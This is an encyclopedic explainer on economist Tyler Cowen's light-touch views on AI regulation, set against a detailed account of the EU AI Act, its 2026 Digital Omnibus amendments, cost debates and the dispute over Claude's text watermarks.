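# Tyler Cowen's criticism of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

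## Who Tyler Cowen is and what the EU's AI law requires

Tyler Cowen is an American economist and blogger who wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence lightly and has criticised Europe's approach to regulating technology. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024, although some of its heaviest duties do not apply yet. Cowen's allies and critics disagree about how burdensome the law is and whether regulation explains why Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI.

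### Cowen and his audience

Cowen holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics at George Mason University in Virginia and chairs the university's Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours market-oriented policy. He reaches most of his readers outside academic journals. Since 2003 he has written the economics blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. He was a columnist for the New York Times and then, for roughly eight years, for Bloomberg. Since April 2025 he has written for The Free Press, an American online publication. He also hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler.

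In 2018 Cowen founded Emergent Ventures, which gives grants and fellowships to people with ambitious projects. It began with $1 million from the foundation of the technology investor Peter Thiel. An offshoot called Fast Grants funded Covid-19 research in 2020; Cowen's official biography, the Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen*, puts its total at more than $50 million across 260 grants. His connections therefore include founders and scientists as well as people who read about economics. A contributor's note, Athenaeum Review's *Tyler Cowen*, describes his latest book as one that readers may explore with an AI assistant, or skip altogether and use the assistant instead.

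### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to *The EU AI Act* by the technology company Thales. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member governments were still working on the text. The model behind a chatbot is hard to sort by use because it has no single use. The final law has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

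Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopted it on 21 May, according to the Austrian regulator RTR. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules when most governments were issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so an American developer selling in Germany has the same duties as a German one.

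Two years later, before all of the Act had taken effect, the EU amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed several others, so older descriptions of the Act often give the wrong dates.

### The four tiers of risk

The Act puts AI systems into four tiers, and the duties depend on the tier.

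The EU bans practices in the top tier outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk based on their purpose, and a system can qualify in two ways. It can be intended for a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Sorting job applicants' CVs is one of the listed uses. A system can also qualify as a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, if that product needs an independent safety assessment.

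The transparency tier covers cases where people might not realise they are dealing with AI. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Companies that offer generative AI must make its output identifiable as AI-generated, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

All other AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest tier, for which the Act creates no duties. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, and it still repeats that figure. The estimate predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the share of systems the law affects now, though it roughly indicates the law's original aim.

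### What a high-risk system would have to do

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have a good deal to do before it can put a new product on the EU market:

- assess what could go wrong and reduce those risks
- use data good enough to limit discriminatory results
- keep logs, so that someone can later trace how a ranking came about
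- write technical documentation for the authorities
- give employers clear information about the system
- design the software so that a person can oversee it
- reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The company will also need a quality management system and an entry in an EU database, and it must keep monitoring the product after the sale. The employer, which the Act calls a "deployer", must provide the human oversight. Both the company and the employer must report serious incidents.

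These requirements are lighter than the list suggests, for two reasons. First, only biometric systems among the listed uses currently involve an outside assessor, so companies can carry out the formal conformity check themselves for the other uses. Second, a system in a sensitive area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, though its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

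### The separate duties on general-purpose models

The models behind chatbots have their own rules because other companies build on them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a single model can form the basis of many products. A weakness in the model can therefore turn up in all of them.

Every provider of such a model has duties on transparency and copyright, and must publish a summary of the data used to train it. Providers have further duties if their model may pose "systemic risk", meaning that it is very capable or very widely used. In practice, these are mostly frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Their providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once it passes a technical threshold, which the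 Commission can change without new legislation.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, shows providers one way to comply. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission.

### Who enforces the Act, and the maximum fines

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, including most high-risk ones. The Omnibus moved part of the national authorities' work to the AI Office, which now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

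Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order providers to reduce risks, fine them, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. It calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The Act caps the fine for each kind of breach at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the caps in a chart.

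| Breach | Maximum fine | For a company with €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Breaking the duties on high-risk systems or on transparency | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

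The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on providers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches. A model provider that misleads the Commission risks the 3% fine, while other companies under the Act would risk 1% for providing misleading information.

The Omnibus lowered some maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. For the 3% and 1% fines on AI systems, their limit is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover that breaches a duty for high-risk AI systems will face a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. Fines for banned practices did not change.

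### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply. It delayed those rules by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by twelve months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The original dates are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

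In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union blamed late preparation. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The result, in the law's words, was "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The EU was admitting problems with implementation, and in the same recitals it kept the aims of the high-risk rules and the level of protection.

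Other changes make the duties themselves lighter:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient understanding of AI, only to take measures that support it.
- AI that merely adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Industrial machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.
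- Small mid-caps may use simplified technical documentation, as smaller firms already could. The Commission estimated that extending such reliefs would help a further 8,250 companies.
- Member states have until August 2027, a year longer than before, to open a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

The Omnibus also tightened parts of the law. It added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office the wider powers described above. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, warned its members not to read the postponement as a general slowdown in enforcement.

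### Which duties bind in December 2026

| Duty | Applies from | Binding on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 | Yes |
| Rules for general-purpose models released since August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
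| Marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Rules for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and grading | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

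The duties that take up most of the Act's text, which would affect companies such as hospital suppliers and makers of recruitment software, therefore do not apply yet. Some systems may never have to meet them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

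The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so any slowdown they have caused among European companies must have come from anticipation. Firms may have paid lawyers early, or shelved a product because they could not tell what the rules would require. These effects can be real, but they are harder to measure than the effects of rules that already apply. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, have had duties under the Act for sixteen months, and the Commission has been able to fine them for the past four.

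### The other EU laws that critics group with the Act

Complaints about European technology regulation often also cover three laws older than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data, including data for training AI. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") may use their position against competitors and business customers. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and the very largest to assess and reduce the wider risks their services create.

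None of the AI Act's duties applied before February 2025, so an argument that regulation held European technology back in the 2010s or early 2020s has to rest mainly on other laws.

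## What Cowen argues and predicts about Europe

Cowen's case against early AI regulation is mostly about the United States, and his remarks on Europe are mostly about growth, debt and birth rates. Neither covers the AI Act's provisions. He may well have discussed the Act on his blog, but readers mostly have to infer his view of specific rules, such as the duties for recruitment software, from his general view of regulation. The Free Press lists eleven columns by him between October 2025 and March 2026, and none has the EU or the Act in its title, though one attacks another foreign technology law, Australia's ban on social media for under-16s.

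### "They've missed the boat, but they'll be okay"

In January 2025, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Cowen in *Tyler Cowen on Everything* whether Europe could still be an economic motor or had missed the boat. Cowen predicted "more of the same". He said Europe had missed the boat but would be okay, and he saw no scenario in which its path turned upward.

Cowen praised Europe's human capital and culture, and thought most of its systems of government worked pretty well. Mounk asked whether life in France or Germany would be much less pleasant in 25 years, or whether Europe would become a sideshow with stagnating but comfortable living standards. Cowen expected the second, which he said was the status quo. He said Europeans could "freeride on the tech advances from other places" and might produce a few more companies like Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker.

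Cowen named debt and low birth rates as the dangers facing Europe. He considered France the weak point on debt. Italy looked less hopeless to him than before, and he wouldn't bet against Germany, which he thought tends to respond well in a crisis. He was more optimistic about the Netherlands, Denmark and especially Sweden.

Regulation does not come up in this exchange, so "missed the boat" is not a claim that AI rules, or any other rules, caused Europe to fall behind.

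In a 2026 podcast interview with the software company Sana, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen offered a cultural explanation for America's lead in AI. The host, Sana's founder Joel Hellermark, had remarked that Americans are much more negative about AI than Swedes. Cowen attributed this to a strain of apocalyptic Protestantism in the United States, and contrasted it with Sweden's cooler, more bureaucratic church and a Swedish sense that the state will look after people. He said America has the "wackier ideas", and that this is also why it has been the centre of AI. If attitudes affect how quickly people adopt a technology, Sweden should have an advantage in using AI even if it builds little of it.

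### Why he wants AI rules to wait

Cowen's reasons for keeping AI lightly regulated come from separate occasions. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. Once rules arrive, much of the economy ends up overregulated (October 2026, about the United States).
2. Light regulation of AI today therefore costs little, because overregulation has plenty of time to catch up (October 2026).
3. AI's gains depend on slow institutions adopting it, and regulation is one of the things that slow them down (2024 and 2026).
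4. Holding off AI regulation should be a priority (January 2025, about the United States).

The claim about overregulation comes from a post of 22 October 2026, which EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach as EU Phases in Its Act* (2026) reported the same day. Cowen was discussing the American economy, and he tolerated light rules because "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". Despite the article's headline, none of the passages it quotes from the post are about Europe. The reporter added the AI Act's timetable.

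That sentence could mean that too little regulation now and too much later cancel out, which is a weak argument. Excessive paperwork in 2060 does not help someone injured by an unsafe product in 2027, so the two mistakes add up. A more charitable reading is that rules grow once they exist, so an industry that is regulated later spends fewer years under bad ones. That is a reasonable worry, but it depends on the growth being close to inevitable.

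EconoTimes objected that Cowen gave no data for his claim and never defined how much oversight would be too much or too little. He also did not say who would gain from a delay and who would lose. Cowen does not appear to have replied. The missing data is forgivable in a short blog post. The lack of a test for too little regulation is a bigger problem, because without one the argument supports waiting just as well in 2036 as in 2026.

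Europe's record so far gives some evidence against the idea that rules only grow. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they applied, though it tightened other parts of the law. However, one amendment in two years is not enough to settle a claim about decades.

The remark about priorities was advice to Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, who were about to lead the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Cowen told Mounk that he would get rid of about two-thirds of all regulations. Since that wasn't going to happen, he advised the two men to pick a few goals. His own choices were holding off AI regulation and deregulating clinical trials, though he said opinions would differ.

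Cowen also makes an argument about foreign rivals in his March 2026 column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to the summary in The Free Press, America's enemies won't slow AI development, even if the US government is tempted to. This argument is hard to apply to Europe because it suits a country that leads the race and could lose its lead, whereas Cowen expects Europe to rely on technology from elsewhere.

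### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen believes AI will take decades to transform the world. At a conference in 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would raise annual economic growth by something like half a percentage point. He repeated the figure to Sana in 2026, saying that if normal American growth is 2%, AI makes it 2.5%. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a description of one of his keynotes that gives the same numbers and attributes the limit to "human bottlenecks."

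Cowen bases his estimate on who would have to use AI. By his count, government, health care, education and the non-profit sector make up roughly half of the American economy. They are sluggish, and they don't go out of business if they ignore a new technology. In many cases start-ups will have to displace them, which can take a generation. The half-point figure also has a precedent in the years from 1995 to 1998, when American productivity growth rose by about that much as firms adopted basic software and better inventory management. Cowen concedes that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but he thinks the limit is how well people use it.

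Patel asked why any sector should lag behind if AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that when one input becomes plentiful, the others hold growth back more. He gave the example of sub-Saharan Africa, much of which lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

Patel also saw a contradiction. People who study progress, as Cowen does, often say that better institutions and regulations could raise growth quickly, and Patel asked how that could be true if billions of extra brilliant workers would hardly make a difference. Cowen replied that most inputs have diminishing returns and that regulation, law and energy supply would remain as limits. But if most inputs have diminishing returns, deregulation presumably does too, and a country that scraps its AI rules will run into another limit.

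Hellermark objected that AI agents will eventually do whole jobs and remove the human bottleneck. Cowen agreed that this would largely happen in call centres in less than ten years, but they are a small part of most economies. He told Sana he would change his mind if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

Cowen gave the same estimate in 2026 as in 2024, although the models had improved enormously in between. This is consistent with his view that something other than the quality of the models limits growth. It also means that only data on growth and adoption, not better models, can count against the estimate.

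### Which predictions anyone can check

| When and where | Prediction | Applies to | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Patel; 2026, Sana | AI adds about half a point to yearly growth | Mainly the US | Roughly. Statistics record actual growth, but growth without AI is an estimate. |
| January 2025, Mounk | Economic performance does not turn upward | Europe | Yes, against growth figures, though Cowen gave no date or threshold. |
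| January 2025, Mounk | Living standards stagnate but stay comfortable | Europe | Yes, around 2050, going by the 25 years in Mounk's question. |
| January 2025, Mounk | Europeans can free-ride on technology from elsewhere | Europe | Partly. Adoption data help, but "can" sets no level. |
| January 2025, Mounk | Things work out if France and Germany muddle through and Italy doesn't "explode" | Europe | Barely. Most bad outcomes would also break the condition. |
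| 2026, Sana | AI automates call centres much more fully in under ten years | No particular country | Yes, by 2036. |
| 2026, Sana | Most of the economy still needs humans in the loop for 20 to 30 years | No particular country | Yes, but not before the 2040s. |
| October 2026, EconoTimes | Overregulation eventually makes up for light rules today | US | No. It has no measure, and the horizon may be centuries. |

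Cowen forecasts more of the same for Europe, which one would predict with or without an AI Act. If growth stays slow, his forecast will have come true, but this won't show that regulation was the reason.

### What it would cost to miss the boost

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 5% larger after ten years, and 16% larger after thirty, than it would otherwise have been. An economy of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years and 181 after thirty. At 2.5% it reaches 128 and 210. Starting from 1% growth instead of 2% barely changes these gaps.

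This illustration uses Cowen's American figures and is not his forecast for Europe. He did tell Sana that "this is an issue for Europe as well", but he was probably talking about deficits, because he had just said that the extra growth would be enough to fix America's budget deficit.

In the keynote that New Savanna describes, Cowen calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. This may be the best link between his views on AI and his worries about Europe. If he is right, a country like France, whose debt he singled out, has more reason than most to adopt AI quickly.

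Missing the whole boost is an extreme case, however. The AI Act imposes no duties on most AI systems, and even its high-risk rules let companies sell their systems once they comply. If regulation instead delayed the boost by two years, the economy would stay about 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If regulation permanently removed a tenth of the boost, the loss would be about 1.5% after thirty years. These would still be large sums, to be weighed against whatever harm the rules prevent. Cowen's estimate of AI's total effect doesn't measure how much of it regulation would remove.

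### Does slow adoption make early rules cheaper?

Cowen treats regulation as one bottleneck among many, but this may not help his case. By his own logic, loosening one constraint achieves little while a tighter one remains. If a hospital needs five years to retrain its staff and reorganise its work around a new AI system, and the supplier spends one of those years on documentation and testing, the hospital may lose no time. Early rules would then do little harm, because institutions wouldn't have moved any faster without them.

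The delay does more harm when one step has to wait for another. Cowen gave Patel the example of a drug that arrives in 10 years instead of 20 thanks to AI, but still has to go through clinical trials at the end. Some of the AI Act's high-risk duties will work this way, since a company must complete its assessment before it can sell its product. Start-ups probably have the most to lose from this wait, because they often have no other product to bring in revenue. Cowen is counting on start-ups to replace sluggish institutions.

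The sectors Cowen worries about partly overlap with the Act's high-risk areas. Education and parts of government are on the Act's list, and some medical AI falls under the rules for regulated products. So if his argument has force against the Act, it is mainly against these high-risk rules. It has much less force against the duties on general-purpose models, because those fall on the developers, and Europe can free-ride on what developers elsewhere build as long as they keep selling in Europe.

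Slow adoption could also support Cowen's position, though he doesn't make this argument himself. If AI spreads slowly, many of its harms will too, and legislators will have time to watch before they act. But he told Mounk that change will happen quickly where it can, and gave the example of students cheating on tests. Software that grades essays or ranks CVs, both high-risk uses under the Act, seems closer to that example than to rebuilding a hospital.

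On balance, slow adoption weakens the claim that the Act as a whole will greatly damage growth. It does not weaken the narrower complaint about rules that hold up new companies in sectors that are slow to adopt AI.

### The statement he signed

In 2026 Cowen and hundreds of other economists, AI researchers and technology figures signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that seems at odds with his criticism of European AI regulation. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the signatories ranged from Cowen to the left-wing Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions possible large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers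 and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI".

The economist David Henderson, in *This is something*, accepted the points about AI's power and its economic effects but objected to the call to action. He complained that the signers don't say how policymakers would carry it out, and "steer" sounded to him a lot like government control. He was "somewhat disappointed" that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed in Cowen's co-blogger, Alex Tabarrok, whom he considers more free-market than Cowen.

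Henderson probably reads too much into one verb. The statement doesn't mention any law, agency or duty, and someone who opposed every article of the AI Act could sign it in good conscience. A guardrail might be a liability rule or a company's own safety test. The statement's urgency fits less well with Cowen's other views. He could coherently say that research and institution-building should start now while binding rules wait. But the statement describes a possible transformation much faster than the Industrial Revolution, while Cowen prefers to compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years. He expects AI to be quicker than that, though still slow enough that most years will feel "kind of normal".

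## Whether the AI Act is as heavy a burden as its critics say

Cowen has left the detailed case against the AI Act to others, and none of the critics and defenders below is replying to him.

### What the critics object to

The economist Luis Garicano and Pieter Garicano criticise the Act in Silicon Continent, their newsletter about European growth. In a 2024 essay, Pieter Garicano imagined a start-up that has built an AI tutor and listed fourteen things it would have to do to release the tutor in the EU. He opened the essay by disclosing that a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme Cowen founded, would pay for him to work full time on the newsletter for a few months. The essay doesn't discuss Cowen, though, and anyone can check its claims against the law.

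His main economic point is that fixed costs take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. Technical documentation costs roughly the same whether a product has a hundred users or ten million. He compares the requirement to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford but a local bakery can't.

Garicano also counts more than 55 authorities that will enforce the Act. This overstates what a company would face, because about half of them only supervise the organisations that carry out outside assessments, which most listed high-risk uses don't need. Still, a start-up that sells across the EU could have to deal with a different market surveillance authority in each country. The Omnibus does more to help large developers with this problem. Under the amended text, the AI Office supervises a company that builds an AI tutor on its own general-purpose model,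 while national authorities still supervise a start-up that builds the same tutor on someone else's model.

Some items on his list don't apply to a European tutoring start-up. It wouldn't need a certificate from an outside body, and only providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The school would carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. His claim that two humans must supervise an AI bank teller is also overstated. The rule he quotes requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, and the Act exempts systems that only check that customers are who they say they are.

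The complaint about unclear categories is better supported. Companies decide for themselves which category they are in and risk a fine if they get it wrong. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this but missed the deadline, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, less than three months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

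Confusion about the Act can keep products out of Europe even where the law allows them. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, from autumn 2025, offers one anecdote, about an American entrepreneur who would not bring his adaptive teaching tool to Europe because he thought it would soon be illegal there. The Act would classify such a tool as high-risk rather than ban it, although it does ban using AI to infer students' emotions.

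Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting of the Act, now has doubts about it too. He told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that ChatGPT had put lawmakers under enormous time pressure, and that they had added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. According to Silicon Continent, he wants the EU to stop the Act and undo or substantially change what already applies. He said closing specific legal gaps would have been better than "betting on one big throw".

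Fredrik Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, welcomed the interview but thinks the problems go beyond the late additions, to the Act's basic legal concepts. He also suspects that changing the AI Act alone would achieve little, because companies also have to deal with the GDPR and other digital laws. Mazzini's change of mind is striking, but he mainly criticizes the chapter on general-purpose models. The rules that would apply to an AI tutor were planned before ChatGPT existed.

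### A teacher's quiz tool

Simon Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, gives the critics a better example than the start-up. Grimm imagines a maths teacher who, in spring 2028, spends a weekend building a tool that uses weekly quizzes to generate homework at each student's level. Grimm built a version himself in 20 minutes. He wrote before the Omnibus was final, so the example needs checking against the amended law.

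The Act applies only if the tool is an AI system, and one of Grimm's readers questioned whether it is. The Act probably doesn't cover a program that gives worksheet B to everyone who scores below 60%, even if a chatbot wrote the code, because an AI system in the legal sense infers its outputs rather than just following fixed rules. The Act does cover a tool that uses a language model to mark the answers or write the homework.

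Someone also has to be the provider. A person who builds a system and puts it into service for their own use counts as one, even without selling it, but it is less clear whether the provider here would be the teacher or the school that employs him. The teacher could also become a provider by setting up an existing chatbot for this purpose. The chatbot's developer would then have to help him comply, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that, under the draft guidelines, ruling out these uses in the terms of service may not be enough if the developer markets its product for them.

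The tool is high-risk because of point 3(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. That point covers AI "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" in schools, including when the results steer a student's learning. The tool does both, through its quiz and its homework. The Omnibus did not change Annex III, so Grimm is still right that the tool is high-risk. Annex III also sets no minimum number of users, so a tool used by a class of 25 is covered just as one with a million users would be.

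Several exemptions might seem to help:

- **Personal use.** This fails because the teacher uses the tool at work. A parent who built it for a child at home would have none of these duties.
- **Research or testing before release.** Grimm rules this out because real students would be using the tool for real homework.
- **Systems already in use.** This covers only tools launched before 2 December 2027, so spring 2028 is too late.
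- **Low-risk tasks.** The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, and the teacher could say he checks the homework before handing it out. But this exemption never covers profiling, and tracking each student's level looks like profiling. Modulos, a compliance software company, reads the draft guidelines as presuming that tools which steer learners do profile them.

The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty that comes with the low-risk exemption, but the final Omnibus kept it with a shorter form.

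The teacher could avoid most of this by changing the design. If the tool wrote homework at three levels and he decided who got which, it wouldn't evaluate anyone and would probably fall outside Annex III. If he keeps the original design, he or the school has these duties:

| Duty | What it means for the quiz tool | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the tool could harm students, for example by underrating some of them, and reduce the risk | Nothing |
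| Data quality | Check the test data. The rules on training data probably don't apply, because he trains no model | Nothing important here |
| Technical documentation | Describe how the tool works and how he tested it | Small mid-caps may now use the simplified form for smaller firms |
| Quality management | Write down procedures for building, testing and correcting the tool | Most small and medium-sized firms may simplify parts of it, where only the smallest could before |
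| Logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | Build these into the software | Nothing important here |
| Conformity check | Carry it out himself, sign a declaration and register the tool | Nothing for this use |
| Monitoring after launch | Track how the tool performs and report serious incidents | The Commission must publish a template by September 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The school assesses how the tool could affect students' rights | Schools may refer to relevant parts of their GDPR assessment or include them |

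The reliefs for small firms may not help him, because they apply to enterprises and a state school probably isn't one. A start-up selling the same tool could use them.

So Grimm is right about the law if the tool uses AI and tracks individual students. But he concedes that most people in the teacher's position won't know about the Act, and that authorities may not have the capacity to pursue every breach. The Act would therefore probably stop the teacher only at schools that are careful about following the rules.

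Another reader objected that the tool is not as harmless as it looks, because widespread use would change how children learn. That is a good reason to check a product with a million users, but not to put the same duties on one teacher. A size threshold would solve much of the problem.

### Estimates of the cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, estimated that it would cost €31 billion over five years. CEPS, another think tank, had led a study for the Commission that put compliance at up to about 17% of the cost of a high-risk system, and the Center applied that percentage to AI spending in general. The Center also warned that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for a single high-risk system.

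The CEPS researchers objected that they had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, and only for firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch. Many firms already have one, and a firm doesn't need a new one for every product. The researchers had the better argument. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems, the Center's method would give about €3 billion instead of €31 billion.

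Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) gives a newer figure of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which it attributes to the Commission. Even that range supports Garicano's point about fixed costs, because the upper figure is about 20% of a year's revenue for a product that earns €200,000 but only 0.2% for one that earns €20 million. Grimm finds it plausible that costs will resemble those of the GDPR, which he puts at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms, but he doesn't explain why a law with a much narrower set of heavy duties would cost as much.

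Measured costs would be better evidence than any of these estimates, but none seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. This is unsurprising for the high-risk rules, which don't apply yet.

### What the defenders say

Defenders of the Act point out that much AI falls into its lowest tier, which imposes no new duties. They also argue that one set of rules for the whole EU is easier to follow than separate laws in dozens of American states.

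Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, wrote that only about ten companies in the world build models covered by the Act's strictest safety requirements, and that these companies can easily afford to comply. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Tamkivi is a partner in a venture fund that invests in European start-ups, so one might have expected him to side with the Act's critics.

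Tanya Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, attacks the Act but largely confirms this picture. She reports that 12 developers have probably trained a model above the Act's computing threshold, of which seven are American and one is European. She thinks this is unfair to American firms, especially because the Act calculates fines from worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and she puts its yearly AI revenue at $13 billion. A maximum 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of that AI revenue. But the maximum fine for breaking the law is a poor guide to the cost of complying with it.

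Uuk and Tamkivi have a good answer to complaints about the rules for AI models, but it doesn't apply to the start-up with an AI tutor or the teacher with a quiz. Grimm accepts both points. He wants to keep the rules for the most powerful models, because they address risks such as cyberattacks, and to ease or remove the high-risk rules. His position seems the most reasonable, since the high-risk rules are the ones that can put heavy duties on people with few resources.

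The Act may also give regulators information that American law would not. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported one of its 2026 safety incidents to the AI Office. It also says that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, though the EU duty has gaps as well.

### The dispute over watermarks

In August 2026 the Act began to affect people who had probably never thought about it when Anthropic announced that new versions of Claude would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act's transparency rules. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude normally uses a random number to choose between next words that would work equally well. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding words, so someone with the key can later estimate how likely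 it is that Claude was involved.

Anthropic expects its text watermarks to have no practical effect on quality, speed or price. The complaints were mostly about what happens to users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that text a person wrote might trigger detection after Claude only proofread or translated it. The risk is probably small for proofreading, because Claude changes few words, but greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word.

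Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology policy blog, argued that the EU had aimed the rule at deepfakes, which he thinks turned out to be a minor problem, and that it will mainly give people hostile to AI a way to accuse honest users. He is too quick to dismiss deepfakes. The EU added its ban on non-consensual sexual images in the Omnibus because tools for making them had spread, although watermarks in text don't help stop such images. His worry about false accusations is more convincing, because a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited it.

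The Act isn't responsible for all of this. Masnick notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up or translated. Anthropic marks such text anyway, and does it worldwide because, it says, it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. CREATe, a British research centre, points out that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day. The episode shows that a rule can burden users even when it is cheap for the company, and estimates of compliance costs leave that burden out.

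### Was the postponement an admission or a concession?

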